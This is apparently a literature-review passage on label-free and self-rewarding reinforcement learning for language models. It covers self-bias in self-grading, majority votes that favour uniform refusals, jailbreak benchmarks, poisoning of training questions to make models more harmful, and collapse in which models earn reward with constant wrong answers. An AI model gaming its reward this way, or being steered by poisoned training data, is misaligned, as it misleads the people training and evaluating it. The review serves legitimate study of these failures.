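A model that grades its own answers can introduce a bias through the reward. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, measured this *self-bias* as the average difference between the score a model gives its own output and the true score. They tested six existing models, including GPT-4 and LLaMA2-7B, without training them. Each model produced an answer, then criticized and revised it up to ten times, keeping a revision only if it scored it higher than the previous version. The tasks were translation into English, writing text that had to include a list of given concepts, and mathematics.

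Each translation could score from −25 to 0, losing one point for a minor error and five for a major one. For each model, a graduate student rated 50 translations from Yoruba at the start and 50 after ten revisions. GPT-4 overrated its own translations by 8.1 points at the start and by 14.6 after the revisions. The gap grew from 9.6 to 17.6 points for Gemini and from 19.6 to 21.9 for GPT-3.5. The student found no measurable improvement in the translations, though an automatic measure of fluency rose.

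Xu and colleagues then imitated one step of *self-rewarding* training, in which a model writes several answers and trains on those it scores highest, but they stopped before the training. With one candidate per sentence, LLaMA2-7B overrated its translation by 8.8 points. When it chose the best of 32, it overrated its choice by 20.9 points. Mixtral's overrating rose from 12.4 to 18.5 points.

Much of this increase would occur even if the model had no preference for its own text. Suppose a judge's scores are right on average but have a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points, and all 32 candidates are equally good. The highest score will be about 10 points too high because the judge picks the candidate with the largest positive error. Keeping only revisions that score higher has the same effect.

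An experiment that involved no selection gives better evidence of a preference. Xu and colleagues took 100 translations from a different system and had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini rewrite them, each in its own style. GPT-4 and Gemini had scored the originals too low. After the rewriting, all three models' scores rose relative to the true quality, which had mostly fallen.

Either cause would harm reinforcement learning with the model as judge, because the responses with the most inflated scores would get the largest rewards. Using a larger model may help somewhat, since the self-bias of the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA2 levelled off after the fifth revision, while that of the smaller versions kept growing. A majority vote on final answers avoids the problem, because the style of a response doesn't affect its reward.

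### How a vote treats refusals

A vote can still favour one kind of behaviour over another if the training questions include requests that a model should refuse. Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) studied this using TTRL in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, so their results are direct evidence about label-free reinforcement learning. They trained five instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on AMC problems, without a KL penalty. They used another model, Llama Guard 3, to measure how often each one responded harmfully to three collections of requests designed to get around safety training.

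Training on mathematics alone had little effect on the rate of harmful responses, which changed by no more than 6 percentage points in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and collection. The exception was Llama-3.2-3B on one collection, where the rate fell from 35% to 5%.

The researchers then added unsafe requests to the training questions, six for every ten AMC problems. The table shows the percentage of harmful responses to other requests from the same collection, before and after training.

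| Model | JailbreakV-28k | WildJailbreak | Llama Artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 27 → 5 | 41 → 3 | 74 → 0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 22 → 10 | 36 → 2 | 82 → 94 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9 → 2 | 6 → 1 | 18 → 0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5 → 1 | 35 → 16 | 8 → 0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1 → 1 | 3 → 0 | 90 → 88 |

Harmful responses became less common in 13 of the 15 cases and more common in one. The decrease has to do with TTRL's need for a short final answer to vote on, since for a response in ordinary prose it used the last token. Refusals tend to end in the same stock phrases, so their votes match more often than those of responses that comply, which end in many different ways.

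Suppose that three of ten rollouts refuse and end identically, while the other seven comply and all end differently. Refusal wins with three votes, against one for each compliant ending. Each refusal gets an advantage of +1.53 and each compliant response gets −0.65, although most of the rollouts complied. As with the wrong answer to the discount question, the refusals win because they match one another.

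Khattar and colleagues say that training amplifies whichever behaviour dominates at the start. The table fits a slightly different rule, that the vote favours the most *uniform* behaviour. In three cases the model initially gave harmful responses to most of the requests, and the rate rose in one, barely moved in another and fell from 74% to zero in the third. How the program extracts an answer also matters. In preliminary runs, the researchers gave every response without a number the same empty answer, which strengthened refusals further in some cases, though not consistently.

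The size of these effects is uncertain. The untrained Llama-3.2-1B gave harmful responses to 20% of the WildJailbreak requests in the mathematics-only experiment but to 6% in the mixed one. For Llama Artifacts, the figures were 0% and 18%. Because the results for the same untrained model varied this much between experiments, the rise from 82% to 94% could be partly noise, but the fall from 41% to 3% is much harder to explain as noise.

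A low rate of harmful responses also doesn't mean that the model became better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones, because a model that produces nonsense would score as perfectly safe. The next table gives AMC accuracy in percent, with a range where it varied with the set of unsafe requests used.

| Model | Before training | Mathematics only | With unsafe requests | With harmless instructions |
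|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 8.0 | 14.8 | 10.7–13.3 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.0 | 37.7 | 32.3–36.0 | 33.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 6.2 | 10.8 | 1.2–6.1 | 6.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.0 | 31.5 | 18.1–21.7 | 16.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.5 | 14.0 | 0–9.0 | 9.5 |

The mixed runs lasted 350 steps instead of 250 so that the models would see as much mathematics as in the unmixed runs. The Qwen models still lost part of their gains, and the Llama models often ended below where they had started. Llama-3.2-1B began answering problem after problem with "This is a classic problem, and the answer is 0". Its AMC accuracy fell to 1.2% in the run where its harmful responses to Llama Artifacts fell to zero. The model may therefore appear safer partly because it has collapsed, as He and colleagues saw in mathematics, and answers everything with a refusal or a zero.

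The last column comes from runs in which the added prompts were 50 harmless instructions from a public dataset. These runs made the models more likely to comply with unsafe requests. On JailbreakV-28k, the rate of harmful responses rose from 27% to 38% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, from 9% to 22% for Llama-3.2-1B and from 4% to 20% for Llama-3.2-3B. It rose by only 2 or 3 points for the other two models. Khattar and colleagues suggest that training rewarded the models for following instructions, which made them more compliant in general. This is plausible, but a vote on the last token hardly measures how well a response followed an instruction, so the explanation still needs to be tested.

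Khattar and colleagues also found that someone who controls the training questions can deliberately make a model more harmful, and that a simple filter on answers did not reliably prevent this.

### Safety after self-play on code

In Absolute Zero, the model trains only on programming tasks that it wrote itself, and the reward comes from running code. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested the safety of the released Absolute Zero models, which started from general and coding versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters. On two sets of harmful requests, HarmBench and SALAD-Bench, every model gave a smaller share of safe responses after self-play. The coding models also refused fewer requests for risky code. When the researchers repeated the training for 200 steps on two 7-billion-parameter models and tested them every 10 steps, safety on HarmBench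 declined gradually.

The experiments differed in several ways that could explain the contrast with the nearly flat results for TTRL on mathematics. Khattar and colleagues used instruction-tuned models and trained only small add-on matrices. The Absolute Zero models hadn't been instruction-tuned, so they probably refused less often even before this training. Shao, Ren and colleagues compared each model only with its own starting point, so they can't rule out that reinforcement learning on human-written programming problems would have reduced safety just as much. In that case, neither the self-written tasks nor the missing labels would be the cause.

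Absolute Zero reports that Llama-3.1-8B occasionally wrote worrying chains of thought during training. Zhao and colleagues published one example, which they called an "uh-oh moment", and recommended work on safety-aware training. Reporting it was useful, but it is very weak evidence that self-play gives a model dangerous aims. A training run produces a huge number of responses, and one example doesn't show how often such passages occur. Without a count from the model before self-play, we can't tell whether training made them more common. The reward also didn't favour the passage for its content, because Python checks only the answer and its format. A useful follow-up would sample thousands of responses to the same tasks before and after training, and have judges count the worrying ones without knowing which responses came from the trained model.

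### What carries over to label-free reinforcement learning

Suppose that a share $s$ of a model's responses to a prompt have some trait, such as a political slant. Let $\bar r_1$ be the average reward of the responses with the trait and $\bar r_0$ the average reward of those without it. He and colleagues' formula for the optimum implies that, when the KL penalty is strong, training changes the share by approximately

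$$\Delta s\approx\frac{s(1-s)\,(\bar r_1-\bar r_0)}{\beta}$$

When a model is repeatedly fine-tuned on all of its output, every text counts equally, so nothing corresponds to the difference $\bar r_1-\bar r_0$. The growth that Wang and colleagues and Proskurina and colleagues measured must have come from other sources, such as deterministic generation or an imperfect fit, so their percentages are a poor guide to the effect of a majority-vote reward. On mathematics problems, $\bar r_1$ and $\bar r_0$ should be nearly equal for a political slant, as for the superstitious optimism that Roe and colleagues planted.

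The findings on self-bias apply much better to open-ended tasks that a model judges, as in SCOPE. GRPO could magnify a slight preference, because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. If ten responses are equally good but the judge gives 0.65 to those in its own style and 0.60 to the rest, the advantages are the same as if the scores had been 1 and 0.

However, the formula leaves out the influence of training on other prompts. In Khattar and colleagues' experiments, training on harmless instructions changed the responses to unsafe requests, and in Absolute Zero, safety declined although none of the rewards concerned it. Training can therefore change a trait even when the reward does not depend on it.

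As of December 2026, no published study seems to have measured political leaning or gender stereotypes before and after label-free reinforcement learning. Researchers could do a first test without training any new models, by running CrowS-Pairs or a political benchmark on the public Absolute Zero models and the models they started from.

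## Filtering the tasks and answers that enter training

Self-improvement loops that generate their own tasks usually discard many of them before training. Some filters check the wording of a task, some check how often the model's answers agree, and others check whether a program runs. Several of these filters clearly help prevent collapse. The evidence that they reduce bias inherited from the seed data is much weaker, mainly because few of them measure anything related to that bias.

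### SeRL's four filters

Fang and colleagues apply four filters to the problems that SeRL generates. The similarity filter uses ROUGE-L, a measure of how much two texts overlap. Suppose the texts have $m$ and $n$ words, and the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order has $L$ words (other words may come in between). In its usual form, the score is

$$\text{ROUGE-L}=\frac{2L}{m+n}$$

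SeRL discards a new problem if its similarity score against any existing problem is above 0.7. Suppose the existing problem is "A shirt costs 80 dollars after a 20% discount. What was the original price?" A copy with two new numbers scores 0.86, so the filter removes it. The problem "Shoes marked down by 25% now sell for 60 dollars. How much were they before the sale?" scores only 0.13, so the filter keeps it, although a model could easily make the same mistake on both by adding the percentage back to the sale price.

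The table lists the four filters and the accuracy of LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500 when Fang and colleagues removed them one at a time. The model's accuracy was 47.6% before training and 52.6% after training with all four filters. The last column gives examples of biases that each filter would miss.

| Filter | What it discards | Accuracy without it, % | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
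| Similarity | Problems with ROUGE-L above 0.7 | 48.8 | A misconception that recurs in different words |
| Keywords | Problems with words such as "image", "graph", "map" or "plot" | 48.0 | A pattern in the answers, such as whole numbers |
| Length | Problems under 3 or over 150 words | 47.6 | Any pattern in problems of ordinary length |
| Difficulty band | Problems whose majority answer has under 20% or over 80% of the votes | 11.6 | A wrong answer with, say, 75% of the votes |

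The three text filters seem to matter, since removing any one of them eliminated most or all of the gain on this benchmark. But each comparison rests on a difference of about 20 to 25 of the 500 test problems, so the filters' ranking means little. A text filter can also skew which problems remain. SeRL's keyword list is meant to remove problems that refer to pictures or files, but it would also discard questions about the graph of a parabola or the scale of a map that a model can answer from the text alone.

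Removing the difficulty band did far more damage. The reward kept rising, but accuracy dropped sharply after about 100 steps. The model scored 1.5% on ASDiv, a set of elementary word problems, compared with 89.0% with the band. In one published response, it correctly converted the point (0, 3) to polar coordinates and then gave 0 as its final answer. Shafayat et al. and Rahman et al. saw the same collapse with fixed questions.

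Fang and colleagues blame problems that are too hard for the model to answer consistently, which the lower bound removes. The upper bound may have mattered at least as much. Once nearly every response to a problem is 0, agreement passes 80% and the band excludes the problem, so the model can't earn reward by answering 0 to everything. The experiment removed both bounds together, so it can't separate their effects.

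The training algorithm gives another reason to suspect that the upper bound matters. SeRL uses Reinforce++, which compares each reward with the whole batch, so a problem with unanimous answers can still have a nonzero advantage. Fang and colleagues write that the advantage is zero under both GRPO and Reinforce++, but this is true only of GRPO. Suppose a batch has two problems with 16 responses each. All the responses to the first problem give the answer 0, so each gets a reward of 1. Half the responses to the second agree and get a reward of 1, while the rest get nothing. The mean reward is 0.75, and each response to the first problem gets an advantage of about +0.58, ignoring the KL penalty. Without an upper bound, SeRL therefore keeps rewarding the model for an answer on which its responses already agree.

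### An error shared by three quarters of the rollouts

Because the band measures only agreement, it can admit problems whose majority answer is wrong. Suppose 12 of 16 rollouts answer 96 to the discount question and the other four give the correct answer, 100. Agreement is 75%, so the problem enters training with 96 as its pseudo-label. GRPO then gives each wrong response an advantage of +0.58 and each correct one an advantage of −1.73.

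If the correct answer gets three votes and the other 13 rollouts all give different wrong answers, the correct answer wins with only 19% of the votes, so the band discards the problem. Across these two examples, the band keeps the problem with the wrong pseudo-label and discards the one with the correct pseudo-label.

Whether a shared error passes depends on how common it already is. If each of 16 rollouts independently gives the wrong answer with the probability shown and the correct answer otherwise, the chance of passing is:

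| Probability of the shared wrong answer | 50% | 75% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the problem enters training | 98% | 60% | 7% | Under 1% |

The upper bound limits how far training on one problem can reinforce an error. When 13 of the 16 rollouts give 96, the filter removes the problem. But by then the wrong answer is dominant, and training on other problems that elicit the same misconception can still strengthen it.

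Sampling more answers doesn't help when the most probable answer is wrong. With 64 rollouts instead of 16, the estimate of agreement tends to be closer to 75%, and the chance that the discount problem passes rises from 60% to about 84%. More training problems may not help either. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a bound on how well the trained model generalizes, in which the effect of systematic label errors need not shrink as the number of training examples grows.

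The lower bound has a similar limitation, since it can remove scattered errors and leave the ones that share a misconception. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the share of wrong majorities rises sharply with the difficulty of the benchmark, which is a good reason to leave out problems on which the model can't settle on an answer. Suppose that out of 1,000 generated problems, the vote is right on 700, wrong on 200 because the answers are scattered, and wrong on 100 because of the discount error. If the lower bound removes exactly the 200 scattered cases, the share of wrong votes falls from 30% to 12.5%, but every remaining wrong vote reflects the same misconception. According to Wilson and colleagues' theory, the scattered errors would largely have cancelled out in a big batch anyway, so the gain in accuracy exaggerates how much safer the training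 has become.

### Other rules for accepting a vote

Several methods from 2026 are more selective about which majorities they trust. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) starts from a quirk of GRPO. If a share $f$ of the rollouts gives the majority answer, each of them gets the advantage

$$A=\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}$$

Each response that gives the majority answer has an advantage of +2 when that answer has 20% of the votes, but only +0.58 when it has 75%, so responses are reinforced most strongly when the majority is weakest. To prevent this, the method rewards a majority answer only if its share of the votes and its lead over the runner-up are both large enough. Otherwise, training uses only the answers that the method classifies as likely to be wrong.

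This is sensible protection against accidental majorities, but it works in the opposite direction from SeRL's upper bound, because the more the model's answers agree on a misconception, the more easily it passes. In the discount example, 96 has 75% of the votes and leads by 50 percentage points, so it would pass unless the thresholds were very strict.

When agreement is low, *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) instead has the model check the leading candidate answers itself, and the best one that passes becomes the pseudo-label. If none passes, the program skips the update for that question, which has little downside and avoids training on a guess. As with any self-grading, though, the model may pass an answer that reflects its own misconception. The check also runs only when agreement is low, so a misconception with 75% of the votes may never be checked.

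*TTVS* (2026) has the model rewrite a question into new variations only if agreement on the original lies within a set band. A cap on length then removes variations that are incomplete or overly complicated. The paper supports these thresholds with ablations. However, if the majority answer to the original question is wrong and the question still passes, the loop may produce several more questions that lead the model to the same error.

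### What SeRL's claim about bias rests on

Fang and colleagues claim that SeRL effectively mitigates the bias that comes from generating both tasks and rewards. Their evidence concerns reward accuracy and task variety.

To test the rewards, they measured the cosine similarity between several label-free signals and gold labels on MATH-500. A similarity of 1 means the signal rewards the 16 responses to a problem in the same proportions as the gold label does. With LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct, majority voting averaged 0.75, an entropy-based reward 0.65, and the model's own grading 0.17. This is good evidence for voting over self-grading with a small model. But the test used real problems, so it doesn't measure how often the votes are right on problems the model writes. A method could also average 0.75 and still score 0 on every discount problem. In that example, the vote and the gold label reward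 entirely different responses, so with rewards of 0 and 1 their similarity is 0.

Qwen3-32B rated the generated problems 3.5 to 3.6 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.7 for the seeds. Most of the generated problems had little wording in common with the seeds, and when Fang and colleagues mapped the problems by similarity of meaning, the generated ones were spread about as widely as the MATH training set. These are useful checks against copying and obvious nonsense. However, the generated problems varied less in length than the seeds, which suggests some narrowing. The seeds averaged 78 tokens with a standard deviation of 106, while the problems from each round averaged 57 to 60 tokens with a standard deviation of 27 to 36. The length filter probably accounts for part of the difference.

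None of these measurements traces a bias from the seeds into the trained model. "Bias" in this claim mostly means error in the estimated reward. The paper's appendix on broader impact gives a more cautious account, which fits the experiments better than the claim in the main text. Besides warning about biases in the seed data, it says that models trained on scarce data may learn spurious patterns, especially in high-stakes fields such as clinical decisions. It claims only that the filters maintain basic quality and control difficulty, and it describes filters designed for each field as essential for future use.

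### Running the program before admitting the task

Pu, Weng and colleagues separated the effect of filtering from that of the reward in *Survive or Collapse* (May 2026). They had Qwen3-4B-Base write short Python programs and predict their output, starting from 32 seed tasks. Their data gate runs each program twice and admits the task only if the program finishes without error and gives the same output both times. With the gate off, any response the software can parse enters the training pool.

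They also varied the rewards. A *grounded* solver earns 1 for predicting the real output and 0 otherwise, while an *intrinsic* solver earns the share of the 16 rollouts that gave the same answer. The proposer earns 1 minus the solver's accuracy on its task, which is measured against the real output for a grounded proposer and against the proposer's own predicted output for an intrinsic one.

The table gives accuracy in percent after training, for Python and for a small artificial language used as a control.

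| Proposer | Solver | Gate | Python | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 14 | 53 |
| Grounded | Grounded | On | 71 | 61 |
| Grounded | Intrinsic | On | 67 | 63 |
| Intrinsic | Intrinsic | On | 67 | 60 |
| Grounded | Grounded | Off | 0.2 | 50 |
| Intrinsic | Grounded | Off | 0.6 | 58 |
| Grounded | Intrinsic | Off | 0.2 | 38 |
| Intrinsic | Intrinsic | Off | 0.7 | 18 |

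In the Python experiments with the gate on, a solver trained on agreement alone came within four points of one trained on the real outputs. Training collapsed without the gate under every combination of rewards, even when both rewards used the real outputs. Accuracy on two related tasks, predicting inputs and writing code, also rose with the gate and collapsed without it.

Pu and colleagues track the collapse of the intrinsic solver with the *intrinsic–grounded gap*, the solver's average agreement reward minus its true accuracy. In the discount example, the 12 wrong answers each earn 0.75 and the four correct ones each earn 0.25, for an average of 0.625. Accuracy is 0.25, so the gap is 0.375. If all 16 rollouts gave the same wrong answer, the gap would be 1. In the ungated Python runs with an intrinsic solver, the gap reached nearly 1 within about 200 steps, so the rollouts agreed almost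 completely and were almost always wrong. Measuring the gap requires the real outputs, so a fully label-free loop could not monitor it.

The grounded solvers failed for a different reason. Without the gate, the proposer wrote programs whose output depended on side effects or on details like the arbitrary order in which Python prints a set. Comparing the solver's prediction with one run of such a program gives the solver very little information.

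### Where grounded solvers survived without a gate

The language is artificial, so the model can't have learned it before training. It has 15 operators and two integer variables, and every valid expression has exactly one integer value. For example, ADD(x, MUL(y, y)) equals 11 when x is 2 and y is 3.

Without the gate, the intrinsic solvers again fell well below their starting accuracy, but the grounded solvers stayed close to theirs. The paper abstract's claim that no reward is sufficient without the gate is therefore too broad. Pu and colleagues explain that the language already rules out ambiguous tasks, which makes the explicit gate redundant for a grounded solver. The gate may still help somewhat, since the model with both rewards grounded reached 61% with the gate and 50% without it. The test had 150 expressions, so each score has a standard error of about four points, and the difference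 is suggestive but uncertain.

In the ungated Python runs with an intrinsic solver, training collapsed sooner with a grounded proposer, which has access to real outputs, than with an intrinsic one. Pu and colleagues call this the "Grounded Proposer Paradox". They suggest that a grounded proposer writes cleaner programs, on which the solver's answers can more easily converge. Another possible explanation is that a grounded proposer is rewarded most for tasks that the solver actually gets wrong, and the solver is then rewarded most for giving the same wrong answer every time.

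The evidence for the paradox is thin because it concerns only how fast two runs collapsed, and both ended at the same point. In the artificial language, the run with the grounded proposer finished with higher accuracy than the run with the intrinsic one (38% against 18%). With the gate on, the same combination of grounded proposer and intrinsic solver reached 67% on Python, so it is not harmful in itself.

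### How much leakage the gate can tolerate

Pu and colleagues also tested partial gates, using intrinsic rewards for both roles. They admitted every task that passed the gate and a fraction $\varepsilon$ of those that failed. If a share $b$ of the proposed tasks fails, the share of bad tasks among those admitted is

$$\frac{b\,\varepsilon}{1-b+b\,\varepsilon}$$

If half the proposed tasks are bad, a leak rate of 0.05 produces a pool with about 5% bad tasks, and a leak rate of 0.40 produces a pool with 29%.

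Raising the leak rate from 0 to 0.05 increased the gap in training from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on new tasks of the same type fell only from 67.4% to 66.8%. Accuracy was still 65.1% at a leak rate of 0.20, then dropped to 0.4% at 0.40. At that last rate, a broader average over several kinds of task was 32.9%, slightly above its starting value of 31.3%, so the average alone would not have revealed the collapse on the task being trained. An average could also obscure a bias confined to one type of question.

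Starting strictly and relaxing later didn't help either. When the researchers trained for 150 steps with no leakage and then switched to a leak rate of 0.05, the run kept pace with the strict one until step 400, but by step 500 it was at 48.1%, compared with 68.6% for the strict run. This result is hard to reconcile with the run that leaked at 0.05 from the start and lost almost nothing. Chance differences between runs may be large, so the exact thresholds are less certain than the broad pattern.

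The strict gate gave the best accuracy, but late in that run fewer than 1% of the proposed tasks entered the pool. Pu and colleagues attribute this mainly to the requirement that tasks match the solver's ability, and suggest adding outside tasks from time to time. Without outside tasks, the solver trains mostly on stored ones, which would give it more time to learn any pattern in the early tasks.

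### Stability and false beliefs

The gate can keep training stable without correcting the model's errors. A program that prints round(54.5) passes because it gives 54 on both runs. If most rollouts predict 55, an intrinsic solver gets a higher reward for the wrong answer than for the right one. A grounded reward would correct this error. But even executed outputs can be wrong when the error is in what a program is supposed to do. Chauhan and colleagues found that programs that ran without errors reproduced a planted misreading.

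"Sufficient" is a strong claim, even for stability. The problems in DAPO-17k each have a definite answer, which is the property the gate is designed to guarantee. Yet both He and colleagues and Shafayat and colleagues saw models collapse when they trained on those problems with majority votes. The gated runs used a KL penalty and lasted at most 700 steps of eight prompts, or 5,600 prompts. He and colleagues' default run had not collapsed after about three times as many prompts, but its accuracy declined later. Longer gated runs with intrinsic rewards might decline too.

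### Filters on the form of an answer

Some filters test the answer instead of the task. In their safety experiments, Khattar and colleagues gave zero reward to every response to a prompt whose majority answer was not a number, since the mathematics problems have numerical answers. They intended this to stop the unsafe requests in the training set from affecting the model.

In the successful case reported, which used Qwen2.5-0.5B, the filter prevented the loss in mathematics. The unfiltered run had reduced harmful responses because it rewarded refusals. The filter removed that reward, so harmful responses did not fall. This suits a developer who wants training to affect only mathematics, but it leaves the model as unsafe as it was before.

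The filter failed in two other tests, one on each of two Qwen models. These used prompts that Khattar and colleagues had designed to make training increase harmful behaviour. The filter checks only the form of the final answer, and the program could still extract a number from the responses, so they passed. The filter also would not stop the failures seen in ordinary mathematics training, because 0 and 96 are both valid numbers.

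### Quality gates for open-ended tasks

Open-ended tasks don't have a single answer to count or a program to run, so in SCOPE, Kwan and colleagues use the frozen copy of the starting model to check them. Each task must refer to people, places or things the solver can identify and look up, and be relevant to the Wikipedia article the proposer received. Tasks that pass both checks enter training only if their average grade is between 0.2 and 0.8.

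On Qwen3-8B, these gates made little difference in the first two rounds of training, but after the third the average score was 43.1 with them and 37.4 without, slightly below the starting score of 37.7. Without the gates, the proposer had learned to write generic tasks, which still earned the medium grades that its reward favours. With them, the model kept improving through six rounds and reached 44.8. This suggests that such checks can keep a loop useful for longer, although the evidence covers only one model.

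The relevance check could nevertheless help preserve a bias. If an article describes a group in stereotyped terms, a task that repeats the stereotype is relevant to the article. The judge is also a copy of the model that began the loop, so it may not notice an assumption it shares with the proposer. Kwan and colleagues acknowledge that their gates don't screen for harmful content, and that tasks could reproduce stereotypes or medical misinformation and pass them on to later rounds. They recommend a separate content filter and monitoring of the topics in the training set.

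The difficulty window also depends on the marking scheme. When Kwan and colleagues had a 4-billion-parameter model write the schemes instead of an 8-billion-parameter one, average performance fell by 2.8 points. The smaller model often left out specific facts from the article, so almost any response on the right topic could meet its criteria. A medium grade from such a vague scheme is therefore weak evidence that a task is worth training on.

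### Watching the mix of tasks

Yu and colleagues (November 2026) propose a more ambitious system called Health-Aware Data Allocation. It would compare tasks for similarity, estimate their difficulty from how often the model's answers agree, discard tasks of little value and keep those that fill gaps. If the generated tasks became less varied, it would show the proposer more of the seed dataset. The paper reports no test of the system. It does report an experiment in which seeds changed the variety of generated queries. This supports the idea that prompting can broaden coverage, but it doesn't test whether the system can control a bias.

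Monitoring the task mix would improve on filtering problems one at a time because it could detect shop problems growing from 20% to 60% of the tasks. SeRL's filters would allow that growth as long as the wording varied. A pattern present in every seed would be harder to catch because there would be no change to detect, and showing the proposer more seeds would reinforce the pattern. Estimating difficulty from agreement would also admit the 75% error.

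Developers who already know which pattern worries them could use a simple quota. In the earlier example, the model writes shop problems at 1.2 times the rate at which they appear in its prompt. If the program starts enforcing a 20% limit only after the share has reached 60%, it has to discard 50 of every 100 generated problems, all of them about shops. If it enforces the limit from the beginning, the excess shop problems never become examples for the model to imitate, so the model writes only 24 shop problems per 100 and the program has to discard just five.

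A quota controls how many shop problems enter training, but not how the model answers them. If the majority vote on those problems is still 96, the loop will keep rewarding the discount error until it has a better source of answers.

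## Correcting the reward with information from outside the model

A second source of answers helps only if its mistakes differ from the model's. Suppose a majority vote and a second source are each right on 70% of questions, and training uses only the questions where they agree. If their errors are independent, both are right on 49% of questions and both are wrong on 9%, so at most 16% of the answers used in training are wrong. If they always make the same mistakes, 30% are still wrong. Researchers have tried sources ranging from a reworded question, which adds almost nothing from outside the model, to a person who knows the answer.

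### Asking the question in other words

Co-rewarding adds a second vote, on a reworded version of the question, and gives a response one point for each vote it matches. If the second vote on the discount question is for 100, the five responses with 96 and the three with 100 all earn one point. Each has an advantage of +0.5, while the other two responses get −2. Training no longer penalizes 100, the correct answer, but it doesn't favour it over 96 either. If the second vote is also for 96, the advantages are the same as in an ordinary vote.

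The result therefore depends on how the question is reworded. "After a fifth off, a shirt costs 80 dollars" would probably lead to the same mistake. "Eighty dollars is 80% of the original price" would probably prevent it, but a model with the misconception may not recognize that the two questions are equivalent.

In experiments reported in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), Co-rewarding raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 25.7% to 35.3%, compared with 33.0% for an ordinary vote and 38.9% for gold labels. The method needs no labels and the gain is useful, but average accuracy doesn't show whether rewording corrects misconceptions or only errors that depend on phrasing.

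### Three measures of a biased reward

Tan and colleagues also propose three ways to measure what is wrong with a label-free reward. For rollout $i$ of $G$, let $r_i$ be the reward used in training, $r_i^*$ the reward a gold label would give, and $\tilde r_i$ the reward the model would get from its own answers alone. The measures are

$$\rho_{\text{noise}}=\frac1G\sum_i|r_i-r_i^*|,\qquad \rho_{\text{self}}=1-\frac1G\sum_i|r_i-\tilde r_i|,\qquad \rho_{\text{sym}}=\frac{U}{O}-\frac{a}{1-a}$$

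Here $O$ is the average reward wrongly given (over-reward), $U$ is the average reward wrongly withheld (under-reward), and $a$ is the model's accuracy. The noise measure gives the size of the error. The self-feedback measure is 1 when the reward depends entirely on the model's own answers. The symmetry measure is zero if errors are equally likely for correct and incorrect responses, and negative if they lean towards over-reward.

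On the discount question, a majority vote has a noise of 0.8, because eight of the ten rewards are wrong, and a self-feedback of 1. The symmetry measure is 0.3/0.5 − 0.3/0.7, or about +0.17, which misleadingly indicates under-reward. For a majority vote, this measure cannot be negative on a single question where the majority is wrong. It shows the lean towards over-reward only when questions are pooled. For example, adding a question on which nine of ten rollouts are right brings accuracy to 60% and the measure to −0.9.

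To find out which errors matter, Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on randomly generated arithmetic and added controlled errors to the rewards. More noise slowed learning and eventually caused collapse. At the same level of noise, rewarding too much did more damage than rewarding too little.

They then trained on majority votes and used gold labels to correct some of the rewards. With no corrections, the model reached 57.6%. Removing 10% of the rewards given to wrong answers raised this to 66.6%, removing half raised it to 83.1%, and removing all of them raised it to 96.0%. Restoring every reward wrongly withheld from correct answers gave only 74.8%. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because a wrong majority answer always has more votes than the correct one, so there are more wrongly given rewards to correct.

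If the vote is wrong and the program removes all the undeserved rewards, every response to that question gets zero and the question drops out of the update. The 96.0% result therefore shows that skipping every question with a wrong vote was enough to match gold labels on this task. A remedy may only need to detect wrong votes, without finding the right answers. However, skipping the discount question would leave the misconception in place unless training on other questions corrected it.

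### Several copies of one model

The remedy in the same paper, reinforcement learning with ensembled rewards (RLER), trains two or more copies of the model on different parts of the question set. The copies pool their rollouts, and each response gets the reward

$$r_i=(1-\alpha)\,\bar p(a_i)+\alpha\,\mathbf 1[a_i=\hat a]$$

where $\bar p(a_i)$ is the average share of rollouts that give answer $a_i$, $\hat a$ is the pooled majority answer, and $\alpha$ is the ensemble's estimated confidence in that answer. When confidence is low, minority answers keep some credit. The program also selects which rollouts to train on, and merges the copies into one model at the end.

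The table gives average accuracy in percent. The first two columns cover the six mathematics benchmarks, and the last covers the arithmetic task.

| Reward in training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 25.7 | 13.5 | 41.5 |
| The model's own judgement | 13.4 | 10.9 | 48.3 |
| Majority vote | 33.0 | 14.1 | 57.4 |
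| RLER | 37.5 | 16.2 | 71.5 |
| Gold labels | 38.9 | 17.3 | 93.2 |

RLER comes close to training on gold labels on the benchmarks, but it is almost 22 points behind on arithmetic, where the test problems are new. It also reduced the chance of finding a correct arithmetic answer in 16 attempts from 89.2% to 75.8%, though training on an ordinary vote reduced it further, to 60.2%. Much of the improvement comes from the ensemble. A pooled vote without the other changes reached 67.6% on arithmetic.

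All the copies start from the same model, so they start with the same misconceptions. In the main experiment, the pooled vote was initially only 0.5 points more accurate than the average copy. This advantage grew to 4.9 points partway through training, then shrank to 2.1. Training on different questions evidently makes some errors differ between copies, but there is no obvious reason it would remove a belief that every copy had at the start. If half the pooled rollouts answer 96 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, a response with 96 earns 0.75 and a response with 100 earns 0.15, which is still below average.

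The selection step also separates right majority answers from wrong ones less well than the paper suggests. It kept an average of 12.0 rollouts per question when the majority answer was right and 11.3 when it was wrong. RLER is label-free, but its tests measure accuracy and errors in the reward, not whether a particular bias grows.

### Scoring with another model's probabilities

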